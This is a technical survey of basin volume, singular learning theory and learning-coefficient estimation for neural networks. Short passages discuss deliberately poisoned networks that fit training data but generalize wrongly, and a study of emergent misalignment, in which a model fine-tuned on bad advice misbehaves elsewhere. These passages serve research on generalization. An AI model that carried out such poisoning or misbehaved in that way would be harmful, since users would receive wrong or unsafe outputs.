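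A follow-up post from EleutherAI, the research group behind the paper, reports less encouraging results. Networks trained on modular addition had similar local volumes whether they used the ReLU or GELU activation function, yet more of the GELU networks learned to generalize. The final volumes did not seem to correlate well with how the networks learned. This is weak evidence against the hypothesis, which is about regions within the weight space of one network design, not comparisons across designs.

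### One region or all of them

Scherlis and Belrose quote the original wording of the hypothesis, which refers to a disparity between "basins" but adds that "good hypothesis classes" occupy larger volumes. If the hypothesis is about whole classes of solutions, the size of any single region is irrelevant.

Pakman and colleagues take this view and ask which test accuracy has the largest total volume among the weight settings that fit the training data. The answer doesn't depend on the optimizer, so it addresses only the premise that good solutions fill more space. They then compare this accuracy with the one that gradient training reaches. If training selected purely by volume, the two would match, so any advantage of gradient training must come from something else.

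The two readings are similar but differ in which weights are measured. If A is the set of all fitting weights that generalize well and B is the set of all those that do not, the volume term in the equation above is Pakman and colleagues' comparison, taken under the prior. Scherlis and Belrose, like Huang and colleagues, measure only the parts of A and B they can reach in a straight line from one trained network. This gives lower limits on the volumes of A and B, which do not bound their ratio.

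### What poisoned networks leave open

A poisoned network has more examples to fit than an ordinary one, and that alone could explain part of its smaller volume. In the MNIST experiment by Fan and colleagues, extra examples with correct labels also led to smaller regions, although they improved generalization. Wrong labels seemed to shrink the regions more than the same amount of correctly labelled data, so the number of examples does not fully explain the poisoning result. Still, a small region is a sign that a network has learned a lot beyond its training set, whether what it learned is true or false.

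Poisoned networks are also an unusual kind of failure, because they have to be right on the training images and wrong on very similar ones, which takes a contorted function. Networks can generalize poorly without one. Fan and colleagues' networks trained on 60 MNIST images scored about 68% on the test set, compared with 98% for networks trained on all 60,000, but had the larger regions when both were measured on those 60 images. Showing that deliberately bad solutions occupy small regions therefore does not show that bad solutions in general do.

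The total volume of good regions also depends on how many there are. In a two-class problem with 10,000 test images, there are about 10^2,400 times as many ways to label exactly half of the images correctly as to label exactly 97% correctly. If every labelling had one region of equal size, bad networks would fill almost all of the space. For good networks to fill as much space as bad ones, their regions would have to be larger by more than this factor. A gap of 10,000 orders of magnitude would be ample if each labelling had only one region. But many separate regions can produce the same labelling, and nobody has counted how many belong to good labellings and how many to bad ones.

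Fan and colleagues found that, on the swiss roll and modular arithmetic, ordinary training with larger training sets sometimes ended in smaller regions than those of networks trained on still more data. They defend the hypothesis by suggesting that the small regions may be so numerous that together they fill more space. In support, they note that the volumes differed little, and varied about as much between random seeds as between training sets. They may be right, but their explanation makes the hypothesis hard to test one region at a time, because a large region counts in its favour and a small one can always be explained by supposing that there are many like it.

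Their results on modular arithmetic raise a further difficulty. As they extended training from 500 to 5,000 passes through the data, the training loss hardly changed and test accuracy rose dramatically, but the volume around the network steadily shrank. Fan and colleagues consider this consistent with the hypothesis because training found the larger region first. But if training selected regions in proportion to their volume, it should not keep moving from a larger region to a smaller one, unless the smaller one belongs to a class with more total volume. Volume estimates around single networks cannot show whether it does.

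## The degeneracy account from singular learning theory

The formula for the volume of a low-loss region divides by √det H, so it fails if even one direction has zero curvature. In *singular learning theory*, which Sumio Watanabe began to develop in the late 1990s, such directions are normal. On this account, the best solutions of a neural network form connected sets instead of isolated points. The volume then depends more on how many directions leave the network's predictions unchanged than on how steeply the loss rises in the others.

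### Two units where one would do

Take a network with one input z, two hidden units and four weights:

f(z) = a₁ tanh(b₁z) + a₂ tanh(b₂z).

Here tanh is a smooth S-shaped function with tanh(0) = 0. Suppose the labels are tanh(z) plus noise, so one unit would be enough. If a₁ = b₁ = 1 and a₂ = 0, the network computes tanh(z) for every value of b₂, because it multiplies the second unit's output by zero. These solutions form a line along which the loss is constant, so the Hessian's row for b₂ is all zeros and det H = 0.

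There are other lines of perfect solutions. If b₂ = 0, the second unit always outputs zero, so a₂ is free. If b₁ = b₂ = 1, the units are copies of each other, and any a₁ and a₂ that add up to 1 fit perfectly. The line with a₂ = 0 crosses both of the others, so one can move between any two of these solutions without raising the loss.

*Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (Watanabe, 2022) calls a case *regular* if a single setting of the weights is best and all curvatures there are positive. All other cases are *singular*, including almost every model with layers or hidden variables. According to *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (Watanabe, 2024), the Hessian of a trained deep network generally has far fewer nonzero eigenvalues than the network has weights. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*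 (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) proves that for ReLU networks, every exact solution has a direction of zero curvature, except in trivial networks whose hidden units have only zero weights and biases. This direction exists because neighbouring layers can be rescaled in opposite ways without changing the network's output.

The Laplace approximation uses a single bell curve, which cannot represent two crossing lines. A Gaussian prior keeps the determinant above zero, but the approximation then adds no penalty for a direction without curvature. This is correct for b₂ when a₂ = 0, but wrong for a weight if the loss rises as the fourth power of the distance. The curvature is also zero in that case, yet enough data will still determine the weight.

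### How fast the volume shrinks

Watanabe's remedy is to ask how quickly the volume disappears as the loss threshold falls. Let K(θ) be the expected loss of weights θ on new examples, minus the lowest expected loss that the network can achieve. Let V(ε) be the volume, under the prior, of all weights with K(θ) ≤ ε. For small ε,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the *learning coefficient*, which algebraic geometers call the real log canonical threshold. The *multiplicity* m is a whole number, usually 1, and c is a constant.

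Some small cases show where these numbers come from. Let x and y be weights between −1 and 1, with a uniform prior.

- If K = x² + y², the region is a disc of radius √ε. Its area is πε, so λ = 1.
- If K = x² and y is free, the region is a strip of width 2√ε and length 2. Its area is 4√ε, so λ = 1/2.
- If K = x⁴ and there is only one weight, the region is an interval of length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4.
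- If K = x²y², the region is a cross along both axes, with arms that narrow away from the centre. Its area is 4√ε · (1 + ½ log(1/ε)), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

| K | λ | m | Share of weight space at ε = 10⁻⁴ | Share at ε = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | 1 | 1 | 0.008% | 0.00008% |
| x², y free | 1/2 | 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| x⁴, one weight | 1/4 | 1 | 10% | 3.2% |
| x²y² | 1/2 | 2 | 5.6% | 0.8% |

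A regular model with n weights has λ = n/2, because its low-loss region is an ellipsoid with volume proportional to ε^(n/2). Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Local Learning Coefficient* that λ is the number of extra bits needed to describe the region when the tolerated loss ε is halved.

If K is a sum of parts that depend on separate weights, the learning coefficients of the parts add, which is enough to find λ for the two-unit network. At most points on the line with a₂ = 0, three directions are curved and b₂ is free, so λ = 3/2. On the line where the units are copies, only two directions have positive curvature. A third direction moves b₁ and b₂ apart so that their first-order effects on the output cancel. The output then changes with the square of the movement and the loss with its fourth power, so λ = 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/4 = 5/4. Counting only the positive curvatures on this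 line, at 1/2 each, would give 1, which is too low because it omits the fourth-power direction. A regular model with four weights would have λ = 2.

Harder cases require a change of coordinates. A theorem that Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 guarantees that suitable coordinates exist, in which K becomes a product of even powers. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, gives an example from a small network with three weights:

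K = (ab + c)² + a²b⁴.

Replacing c with s = (ab + c)/(ab²) gives K = a²b⁴(1 + s²) and multiplies the volume element by |a|b². The integral of b² over the region where b⁴ ≤ ε is proportional to ε^(3/4), and the integral of |a| over the region where a² ≤ ε is proportional to ε. λ is the smallest exponent, and the other sets of coordinates needed to cover the region give none smaller than 3/4, so λ = 3/4, half its value for a regular model.

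Researchers can rarely calculate λ for networks of practical interest. Kurumadani (2024) notes in *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* that no method applies broadly. Furman and Lau (2024) write in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* that nobody had calculated λ for any deep nonlinear network, so researchers estimate it by sampling weights.

### The free-energy formula

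The *free energy* F is the negative logarithm of the Bayesian evidence, so a low free energy means high evidence. For N training examples, Watanabe proves that

F = N·L(θ₀) + λ log N − (m−1) log log N + R,

where θ₀ is a setting of the weights with the lowest expected loss, L(θ₀) is its training loss, and R is a random term that stays bounded as N grows.

The formula follows from the volume law. After N examples, weights with excess loss K are less probable than the best weights by a factor of about exp(−N·K). The weights that remain plausible therefore have an excess loss of around 1/N or less, and their prior volume is about

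V(1/N) ≈ c N^(−λ) (log N)^(m−1).

The evidence is roughly this volume times the likelihood of the best weights, exp(−N·L(θ₀)). Taking the negative logarithm gives the formula, with −log c as part of R.

N·L(θ₀) is the total loss from errors that even the best weights make. λ log N is the penalty for narrowing the prior to good weights, and it equals the logarithm of the factor by which the plausible region has shrunk. The term with m subtracts a small amount for crossings such as the one in x²y². With 50,000 examples, log N is 10.8 and log log N is only 2.4.

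For a regular model, the penalty is (n/2) log N, as in the Bayesian information criterion, a formula for comparing statistical models. For the million weights and 50,000 examples considered earlier, this penalty is about 47 times the total log loss of guessing uniformly among ten classes, so the network would score worse than guessing however well it fitted. Murfet and colleagues call this use of the criterion a serious mathematical error, because its derivation requires a regular model. With the correct penalty, a network that fits perfectly scores better than guessing if λ is below about 10,600, so the argument works for this network only if λ is about 2% of n/2 or less.

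### Trading loss against degeneracy

The same formula applies to a neighbourhood of a single minimum, with the *local learning coefficient* of that minimum in place of λ. Lau and colleagues derive this version assuming that no equally good weights nearby are more degenerate. It can be used to compare two regions of the same network's weight space.

Suppose region B has a loss 0.001 higher than region A, but its learning coefficient is lower by 50, and m = 1 for both. Leaving out the bounded terms, the log odds in favour of B are

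50 log N − 0.001 N.

As in the earlier comparison of two minima's message lengths, the region that fits worse has the advantage while data are scarce. B's advantage disappears at about 670,000 examples, where both terms are about 670.

Near the crossing, adding 10,000 examples, or 1.5% more data, shifts the odds from about 100 to 1 for B to 100 to 1 against it. The posterior can therefore favor a crude solution over a wide range of data set sizes, then shift away from it after a small increase in data. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) describes Bayesian learning as a selection between "internal models", the regions in which the posterior concentrates as the data set grows.

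### The generalization error of a Bayesian learner

Watanabe's best-known result is about prediction. Let G be the expected loss of a Bayesian learner on a new example, minus the lowest possible loss. Averaged over training sets of size N,

E[G] ≈ λ/N.

With λ = 1,000 and 50,000 examples, the excess loss is 0.02 nats per example, and doubling the data halves it.

The free-energy formula suggests why. By the chain rule of probability, the average increase in free energy from one more example is the expected loss on that example. The penalty grows by λ log(N+1) − λ log N, which is about λ/N, and the term with m changes too little to matter. This subtraction is only a sketch, because the bounded term R could also vary, and a full proof has to rule that out.

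Like Lotfi and colleagues, Watanabe notes that the model and prior with the lowest free energy are generally not those with the lowest generalization error. Widening the prior changes c, and therefore the evidence, but not λ/N. The conditional evidence scores only the examples after the first M, so c cancels and the penalty is about λ log(N/M).

The learner in this theorem averages the predictions of all weights in proportion to their posterior probability. A single trained network has a different error. For the most probable weights, Murfet and colleagues give an error of C/N, where C is generally larger than λ in a singular model, while C and λ both equal n/2 in a regular model.

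They tested the difference on small networks with three inputs and three outputs, using labels from a random network of the same design. They trained each network by gradient descent, froze the early layers, and then averaged over samples of the 18 weights in the last two layers. In all four designs, the slope of the error against 1/N was lower with averaging than for the single trained network, by between 9% and 58%. A Laplace approximation did far worse than either, which they took as a sign of degeneracy. But it also failed badly when applied to the last layer alone, where they had expected it to be sound, so something besides degeneracy may have been wrong with it.

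### What the theorem assumes

The training examples must be drawn independently from the same distribution as new examples. The weights must lie in a bounded region, and the prior must give the degenerate solutions a positive density. Watanabe points out that Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice in statistics, is zero at singularities, and that λ is then at least n/2. The advantage of degenerate solutions therefore depends on the prior, even in this theory.

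The loss must be analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. ReLU networks fail this condition because each unit has a kink. Murfet and colleagues found similar estimates of λ when they replaced the kink with a smooth curve that closely approximates it, so this failure is probably harmless in practice.

A more serious condition limits how much the difference in loss between any weights and the best weights can vary across examples. The mean square of this difference must be at most a fixed multiple of its mean. This holds if some setting of the weights reproduces the true distribution exactly. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the assumption is for real data. The result also requires the ordinary posterior. *An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models* (2025) notes that the errors behave differently if one raises the likelihood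 to a power other than 1.

The most important limitation is that N goes to infinity while the network stays the same. In that limit, the training loss approaches the expected loss everywhere in the bounded region of weight space, so any network that fits the training data well also predicts well, and poisoned networks no longer exist. The theorem describes how a Bayesian learner approaches the best function, but it does not compare an ordinary network with a poisoned one when both fit the same small training set, which is the comparison the volume hypothesis is about. Letting the network grow with the data would be closer to practice, and Watanabe calls the question of how to study that limit an important problem for the future.

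### Flatness as an exponent

Murfet and colleagues regard the learning coefficient as the correct form of the old flatness argument. Suppose the loss is quadratic in d′ directions, with K = c₁w₁² + … + c_d′w_d′², and constant in the others. The volume of the low-loss region is then proportional to

ε^(d′/2) / √(c₁ · … · c_d′).

The curvatures affect only the denominator, while the number of curved directions determines the exponent of ε. As ε shrinks, a difference in the exponent eventually outweighs any fixed difference in the denominator. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber were therefore right to measure the size of a low-loss region. Later authors should not have summarized that size by a Hessian determinant, because if some directions are free, the comparison between two regions depends on the threshold ε, which the determinant does not include.

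The exponent λ also avoids the problem that Dinh and colleagues raised. Any smooth and reversible change of coordinates multiplies small volumes by a factor that stays between two positive constants. Lau and colleagues use this to prove that λ does not change, so rescaling the layers of a ReLU network cannot alter it.

How much data it takes for the exponent to outweigh curvature depends on the curvatures and the share of free directions. Suppose a network with 1,000 weights has two equally accurate minima, under a Gaussian prior with α = 1. One has a curvature of 0.01 in every direction. The other has a curvature of 1 in half of its directions and is free in the rest. The Bayesian evidence is higher for the gently curved minimum up to about 9,800 examples and higher for the degenerate one after that. If only a tenth of the directions are free, the switch happens at about 10²⁰ examples. The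 claim that degeneracy matters more than curvature therefore holds only if a large share of the directions are free or the dataset is very large.

Degeneracy can also depend on the function the network has to learn. A single unit a·tanh(bz) has λ = 1 if the true function is tanh(z), because a and b must both take particular values. If the true function is zero, the loss behaves like a²b², so it is enough for either a or b to be zero, and λ falls to 1/2. A function that is simple for the network leaves more of its weights free, but this does not explain why such functions should be simple by any other standard.

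Murfet and colleagues looked for the same effect in a ReLU network with five hidden units and 21 weights. They generated data from functions that needed three, four or five units, and their estimates of λ were 0.526, 0.540 and 0.555 respectively. The estimates rose as predicted, but they varied between training sets by about as much as they rose. They are also implausibly low. Every direction with positive curvature contributes at least 1/2 to λ, so an estimate of 0.555 allows only one such direction, and a function that needs five units must determine more than one weight. The experiment therefore supports the prediction only weakly, and the single unit is a better illustration of it.

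### Bayesian learners and gradient descent

The volume law describes the loss surface, so it holds however one finds the weights, but the free-energy formula and the λ/N result require a posterior. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, says a central open question is whether the same geometry predicts which solutions gradient descent selects. Lau and colleagues suspect that SGD also favours a low λ, but acknowledge that the rigorous results cover only Bayesian learning.

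Bayesian posteriors and gradient descent differ most clearly in how they treat solutions that fit equally well. In a Bayesian posterior, a region's share is proportional to N^(−λ) if m = 1. If one region's λ is 50 lower than another's, each doubling of the data multiplies its share relative to the other's by 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, so the posterior ends up almost entirely at the most degenerate solutions. Gradient descent on the full training set has no obvious counterpart to this effect. It follows the average loss, which hardly changes once N is large, so the chance of ending near each solution should level off instead of shifting with every doubling.

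## Hessian determinant or learning coefficient as the measure of volume

For a small threshold ε, and with a multiplicity of 1, the volume of the low-loss region around a minimum follows

log V(ε) ≈ log c + λ log ε.

Researchers who compare minima by their Hessian determinants assume that λ is n/2 at all of them, so they compare the constants c. Those who compare learning coefficients leave out c, because a difference in λ outweighs any fixed difference in c once ε is small enough. But the ε that matters for N training examples is around 1/N, which may not be small enough for this to hold.

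### An exponent that changes with scale

Suppose the excess loss is x² + δy², where x and y lie between −1 and 1 and δ is 10⁻⁶. When the threshold ε is far above δ, y can take any value in its range, and the region with excess loss below ε is a strip with an area of about 4√ε. When ε is below δ, the region is a complete ellipse with an area of πε/√δ, as the determinant formula predicts.

| Threshold ε | True area | Determinant formula | Local exponent |
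|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.40 | 31 | 0.50 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.040 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.0031 | 0.0031 | 1 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.000031 | 0.000031 | 1 |

The local exponent is the slope of log V against log ε at that threshold. It is still 0.52 at ε = 10δ, then rises quickly to 1 as ε falls to δ.

Both curvatures are positive, so the learning coefficient is 1. But at the larger thresholds, neither measure describes the region. The determinant formula gives an area of 31 inside a square of area 4. An exponent of 1 predicts that the area shrinks a hundredfold between the first two rows, but it shrinks only tenfold. If δ were exactly zero, the learning coefficient would drop to 1/2, but the first two rows would hardly change. A learner with far fewer than a million examples cannot tell the two cases apart.

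### Repairing the determinant

One way to repair the determinant formula for networks with zero or near-zero curvatures is to leave out the smallest curvatures and multiply the rest. A reader of the forum post *Hessian and Basin volume* proposed this for comparing minima with the same number of curved directions. The post's author objected that a free direction is infinitely wide, and that leaving it out amounts to giving it a width of 1 in whatever units the weights are measured in.

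The objection matters most when two minima have different numbers of curved directions. If one has 500 and the other has 600, measuring the weights in units a tenth as large changes the ratio of their volumes by a factor of 10^100. When the numbers are equal, the units cancel, but the method still assumes that the free directions extend equally far at both minima. It also requires a clear way to distinguish small curvatures from zero.

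*Hessian and Basin volume* instead recommends adding a constant a to every curvature, which replaces det H with det(H + aI). Part of the constant is the strength of weight decay, if training uses it, because that penalty curves the loss in every direction. The rest represents the spread of the starting weights, which limits how far a flat direction extends the volume to roughly that spread.

These two parts behave differently as the threshold ε changes. In the repaired formula, a free direction has a semi-axis of √(2ε/a). For this to equal the standard deviation s of the starting weights, a must be 2ε/s², which shrinks with ε. With s = 1, this choice gives an area of 0.031 for the example at ε = 10⁻⁴, close to the true 0.040, and it is almost exact at 10⁻⁸. A fixed a makes the volume proportional to ε^(n/2) again, as if every direction were curved, which is correct for weight decay but not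 for a prior.

The repair also assumes that the loss is quadratic. If the loss along a direction is y⁴, the curvature at the minimum is zero, and the formula with s = 1 gives a half-width of 1 at every threshold ε, but the true half-width at ε = 10⁻⁸ is 0.01.

Another suggestion in the same discussion is to estimate the volume of a valley of solutions from the curvature across it and the distance one can move along it before the network behaves differently on a validation set. This suits large networks, whose solutions may form a single connected valley, but the estimate depends on how much change in behaviour one tolerates.

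### Sampling near the trained weights

Lau and colleagues estimate the learning coefficient by sampling weights near the trained weights θ*. Their sampler starts at θ* and repeats the step

θ ← θ − (η/2)·[Nβ∇L(θ) + γ(θ − θ*)] + √η·ξ.

Here η is the step size, ∇L is the gradient of the training loss on a small random batch, and ξ is fresh Gaussian noise with variance 1 in every weight. The gradient pulls the weights downhill while the noise pushes them around. The term with γ acts as a spring that pulls them back towards θ*. The factor β, usually 1/log N, weakens the pull of the loss. After discarding the early steps, one averages the loss over the rest and computes

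λ̂ = Nβ·(average loss − loss at θ*).

With 50,000 examples, Nβ is about 4,600, so an average rise in loss of 0.02 gives an estimate of about 92.

The formula follows from the volume law. If the volume is proportional to ε^λ, the weights with an excess loss near K have a volume proportional to K^(λ−1). The sampler draws them with a probability proportional to K^(λ−1)·exp(−NβK), so K follows a gamma distribution with mean λ/(Nβ). Multiplying this mean by Nβ gives λ.

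This derivation assumes that the volume law already holds at the losses the sampler reaches and that the spring has no effect. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, give the value for a quadratic loss when the spring does have an effect:

λ̂ = ½ Σᵢ Nβλᵢ / (Nβλᵢ + γ).

A direction contributes almost 1/2 if its curvature λᵢ is much larger than γ/(Nβ), and almost 0 if its curvature is much smaller. The sum is MacKay's effective number of parameters. The whole expression is also the local exponent of the repaired determinant volume, if the constant a equals γ/(Nβ) and shrinks with the threshold. For a quadratic loss, the two measures therefore depend on the same curvatures, and the estimator measures the local exponent at a scale the researcher chooses.

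In the example with δ = 10⁻⁶ and γ = 1, the estimate is 0.50 for Nβ = 1,000 and 1.00 for Nβ = 10⁸. Each is the right exponent for its scale, but the learning coefficient is 1.

### Tests against known values

The best test cases are deep linear networks, which multiply their input by a series of matrices with no nonlinear step in between. Their solutions are highly degenerate because many different sets of matrices have the same product, and mathematicians have worked out the networks' learning coefficients. Furman and Lau generated such networks at random, with up to 100 million weights, and their estimates closely matched the theory. However, the theoretical value is for the most degenerate solution, while they sampled around a randomly chosen one. They expected the coefficients at the two solutions to be close but did not know whether they were.

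They also checked whether small batches distort the estimate. For a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units, they compared the sampler with a slower standard method that uses the full data at every step. The estimates agreed for data sets of 100 to 100,000 examples. This shows that small batches distort the estimate little, though both samplers could miss the true value in the same way. The estimate also stayed the same when they rescaled the layers of a ReLU network, with suitably chosen step sizes for different weights.

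*From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) made the test stricter by constructing solutions of different known degeneracy within the same linear network. The most accurate of the five samplers tested adapts the step for each weight to the recent size of that weight's gradients. No theorem explains why it works. The loss of a deep linear network is a polynomial whose degree is twice the number of layers, so its gradient grows faster than that of a quadratic loss. Existing convergence guarantees exclude such losses, and simple samplers of this type can diverge on them.

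For ordinary networks, the evidence is indirect. Lau and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with different learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to lower estimates of the learning coefficient and higher test accuracy, even though most of the training losses had fallen to about zero. The estimate clearly reflects something that the training loss does not. It is harder to say whether that is the exponent of the volume law, because no one knows the true λ of a ResNet18.

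### When the spring hides the loss

The spring should keep the sampler near the trained weights without affecting the average loss. In Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion weights, Ji and colleagues found no setting of the usual sampler that did both. Under standard settings, the sampler moved each weight by several times a weight's typical size and changed the model's predictions. A spring strong enough to prevent this determined the spread of the samples almost entirely, so they carried little information about the loss.

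*Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) describes the same trade-off. It recommends stating the radius the spring allows and checking whether a trend persists across a range of radii.

The estimator clearly failed in Nadaf (2026), *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. Training a language model on a narrow set of bad advice can make it misbehave on unrelated questions, and Nadaf asked whether the weights move in flat directions when this happens. For eight such directions in a model with 14 billion weights, the estimator should have given 4 if all eight were curved, but it gave 0.0006. Taken at face value, this would mean that the loss was almost perfectly flat.

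When Nadaf moved the weights along the directions one at a time, the change in the model's predictions grew as the distance to the power 2.001, which is quadratic growth rather than flatness. The curvature was very small, and the spring had overwhelmed it. If the sampler had settled, the quadratic formula would make the spring about 7,000 times as stiff as the loss, but with only 50 steps in each run, it may not have settled. Eight random directions gave an even lower estimate, 0.00006, so Nadaf kept only the ratio of the two estimates, about 10. Because the estimates came from different procedures, Nadaf treated even the ratio as no more than supporting evidence.

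The estimate can also be negative, although a true learning coefficient cannot. Ji and colleagues show that this happens when θ* is not at a minimum. For one weight with a curvature of 1, Nβ = 1,000 and γ = 1, centring the spring at a θ* 0.1 away from the minimum gives an estimate of −4.5 instead of 0.5, because the sampler drifts downhill and the average loss falls below the loss at θ*. Networks in the middle of training are rarely at a minimum, so this matters when tracking λ̂ through training.

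To avoid the sampler's problems, Ji and colleagues directly computed the curvatures for each of the 144 attention heads and feed-forward blocks of Pythia-1B. They measured loss by how much the model's predictions changed on strings of nested brackets, then evaluated the quadratic formula at different values of the scale Nβ/γ. The sum never leveled off, as it would after including all the curved directions if some were clearly curved and the rest free. Between 10⁴ and 10⁶, each tenfold increase in Nβ/γ roughly quadrupled the sum, and the next two tenfold increases multiplied it by 6.7 and 8.4. Terms beyond the quadratic contributed only about 0.03% where they could check them. At these scales, the estimate is therefore a count of curvatures above a cutoff, and there is no natural place to put the cutoff.

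### A measured exponent of n/2

A result from Scherlis and Belrose seems to contradict the degeneracy account. They varied the KL threshold that defines the region around a trained network and plotted the log of the region's volume against the log of the threshold. For Pythia 31M, the slope was consistent with n/2, where n is the number of weights. The slope was similar for an image classifier at thresholds between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻² nats. One would expect a slope of n/2 if every direction were curved, but estimates of the learning coefficient are far lower than n/2.

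The first of their two explanations is that limiting changes in behaviour is stricter than limiting the training loss, and leaves fewer directions free. This may be part of the answer, but Ji and colleagues also used a KL divergence. Their sum was still growing steeply at the largest scale, so it must have included less than about 2% of the directions in a typical component at Nβ/γ = 10⁶. However, they varied only one component at a time, and strings of brackets test much less of a model's behaviour than ordinary text.

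The second explanation is that their Gaussian prior cuts off the flat directions. But a prior gives a free direction about the same length at every threshold, so that direction should add nothing to the slope, and the prior should pull the slope below n/2. To test their idea, they propose replacing the prior with an extra quadratic term in the cost. That term would give a slope of n/2 whether or not the network is degenerate, just as a fixed constant added to the Hessian does.

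A simpler explanation is their method of measurement. It finds how far one can move from the trained weights in random directions before reaching the threshold, and computes the volume from the n-th power of that distance. If the loss is x² and y is free, a ray at 45 degrees reaches a threshold of ε at a distance of √(2ε). The square of this distance is proportional to ε, which suggests an exponent of 1, although the region is a strip whose area is proportional to √ε. Only rays almost parallel to the strip would reveal the difference. In millions of dimensions, practically every random ray has a component in a steep direction, so the distance grows as √ε and the computed volume as ε^(n/2), however many directions are free. The slope is therefore good evidence that the KL divergence grows quadratically along these rays, but not that every direction is curved.

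### The rank of the Hessian and the learning coefficient

Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, prove an inequality that connects the two measures. At any local minimum of the expected loss,

rank H ≤ 2λ,

where the rank is the number of nonzero curvatures and λ is the local learning coefficient. The loss has to be analytic, but the theorem does not require that the network can represent the truth.

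The proof uses a smooth change of coordinates, which leaves λ unchanged, to write the excess loss as |u|² + R(v). Here u has one coordinate for each nonzero curvature, and R is never negative and has no quadratic part. Dropping R can only enlarge the low-loss region, and the volume exponent for |u|² alone is half the number of coordinates in u. So λ is at least half the rank of the Hessian.

The learning coefficient λ exceeds half the Hessian's rank when the loss rises in a direction without curvature. Muta and Imaizumi give an example in which a product of two matrices, with 26 weights in total, has to reproduce a matrix of rank 1. At one perfect solution, the Hessian has rank 14 and λ is 7. At another, the rank is 12 but λ is still 7, because moving two groups of weights together raises the loss at fourth order. Counting the directions with curvature would make the second solution look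 more degenerate, although the volume of the low-loss region around each solution shrinks with the same exponent.

They also tested the inequality on small networks with GELU units, a smooth alternative to ReLU. Twice the estimated λ, or 2λ̂, was roughly an upper limit on the number of large curvatures. The rank itself was hard to determine because the curvatures decreased gradually towards zero, so they suggest using 2λ̂ to decide which ones to ignore. The results were unclear for ReLU networks, which are not analytic.

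An estimate at finite scale can violate the inequality without contradicting the theorem. For x² + δy², the rank is 2, but with γ = 1 and Nβ = 1,000, 2λ̂ is only 1. The smaller curvature is not zero, but ignoring it is reasonable for that amount of data.

Muta and Imaizumi use the inequality to bound the gap between training and expected loss. The bound grows with √(λ/N) and applies to any training method, not only Bayesian learning. It covers weights within a small distance r of a best solution and includes an extra term proportional to r². But the gradient of the expected loss is zero at such a solution, so weights that close already have an excess loss of at most about r². The bound therefore applies only after training has found a solution that generalizes, and cannot explain why that solution generalizes.

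### Choosing a measure

The learning coefficient is the right measure of how a Bayesian learner's preference between two regions changes as data accumulate without limit. Its estimate λ̂, computed at fixed settings, measures how many directions in weight space the data determine at a given scale. This makes λ̂ suitable for following one network through training, provided that the spring holding the sampler near the network's current weights is weak enough for the loss to affect the estimate and strong enough to keep the network's predictions intact.

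Comparing an ordinary network with a poisoned one requires the volumes themselves at a particular threshold, and the constant c can matter as much as the exponent. At ε = 10⁻⁴, lowering λ by 50 increases the volume by a factor of 10^200, while lowering the curvature by 1% in each of 100,000 directions increases it by a factor of about 10^218. For this comparison, the determinant with a constant that depends on the threshold is the better approximation, as long as the loss is close to quadratic throughout the region. If it is not, one can add up the local exponents over a range of scales. In the example with δ = 10⁻⁶, the exponent is about 1/2 from ε = 10⁻² to 10⁻⁶ and about 1 from there to 10⁻⁸, so the area falls by a factor of about 10⁴ over the whole range. Scherlis and Belrose suggest doing this for real networks by running the sampler at a series of scales. This would be much slower than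 measuring along random rays but could be used to check those measurements.

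## How basin volume is estimated and where the estimates fail

Most reported basin volumes for trained networks come from one procedure, which measures how far the weights can move in random directions before the network changes too much. It requires only repeated evaluations of the network, so it works for models with millions of weights. But in so many dimensions, it nearly always gives a volume that is far too small, and the error can exceed the differences researchers want to measure.

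### Averaging over random directions

Start at the trained weights, pick a random direction u, and move along it until the loss crosses the threshold. Call the distance r(u). After k directions, the estimate is

volume ≈ Vₙ · (1/k) · [r(u₁)ⁿ + … + r(u_k)ⁿ],

where Vₙ is again the volume of a ball of radius 1. The n-th power appears because a narrow cone of length r has a volume proportional to rⁿ in n dimensions, and the region is made up of such cones. For the ellipse considered earlier, with semi-axes of 0.2 and 0.1, r² lies between 0.01 and 0.04 and averages 0.02 over all directions. Multiplying by V₂ = π gives the correct area, 0.063.

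The estimator is *unbiased*, so its average over many repetitions with fresh directions approaches the exact volume, even if each repetition uses only one direction. This guarantee is of little use in high dimensions.

### Why the estimate is almost always too small

Suppose the region is an ellipsoid with semi-axes R₁, …, Rₙ. The distance to its edge along u satisfies

1/r² = u₁²/R₁² + … + uₙ²/Rₙ².

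In an ellipsoidal basin with n semi-axes Rᵢ, the radius r along a unit vector u satisfies 1/r² = Σ uᵢ²/Rᵢ². If u is random, each uᵢ² averages 1/n. In high dimensions, 1/r² is therefore close to the average of the values 1/Rᵢ² for almost every direction, so r² is close to the harmonic mean of the squared semi-axes. The volume depends on the product of the semi-axes, so the correct radius for estimating it is their geometric mean, which is larger than the typical r unless all the semi-axes are equal.

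In a 1,000-dimensional ellipsoid with half the semi-axes Rᵢ equal to 1 and half equal to 0.01, the average of 1/Rᵢ² is about 5,000, so the radius in a typical direction is about 0.014. The geometric mean of the semi-axes, which determines the volume, is 0.1, about seven times as large. Because volume scales with the thousandth power of the radius, using the typical radius underestimates the volume by about 850 orders of magnitude.

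The estimator is still unbiased because a few directions lie almost entirely along the long axes, where the radius is about 0.7. They account for nearly all of the average, but only about one in 10^850 random directions is among them.

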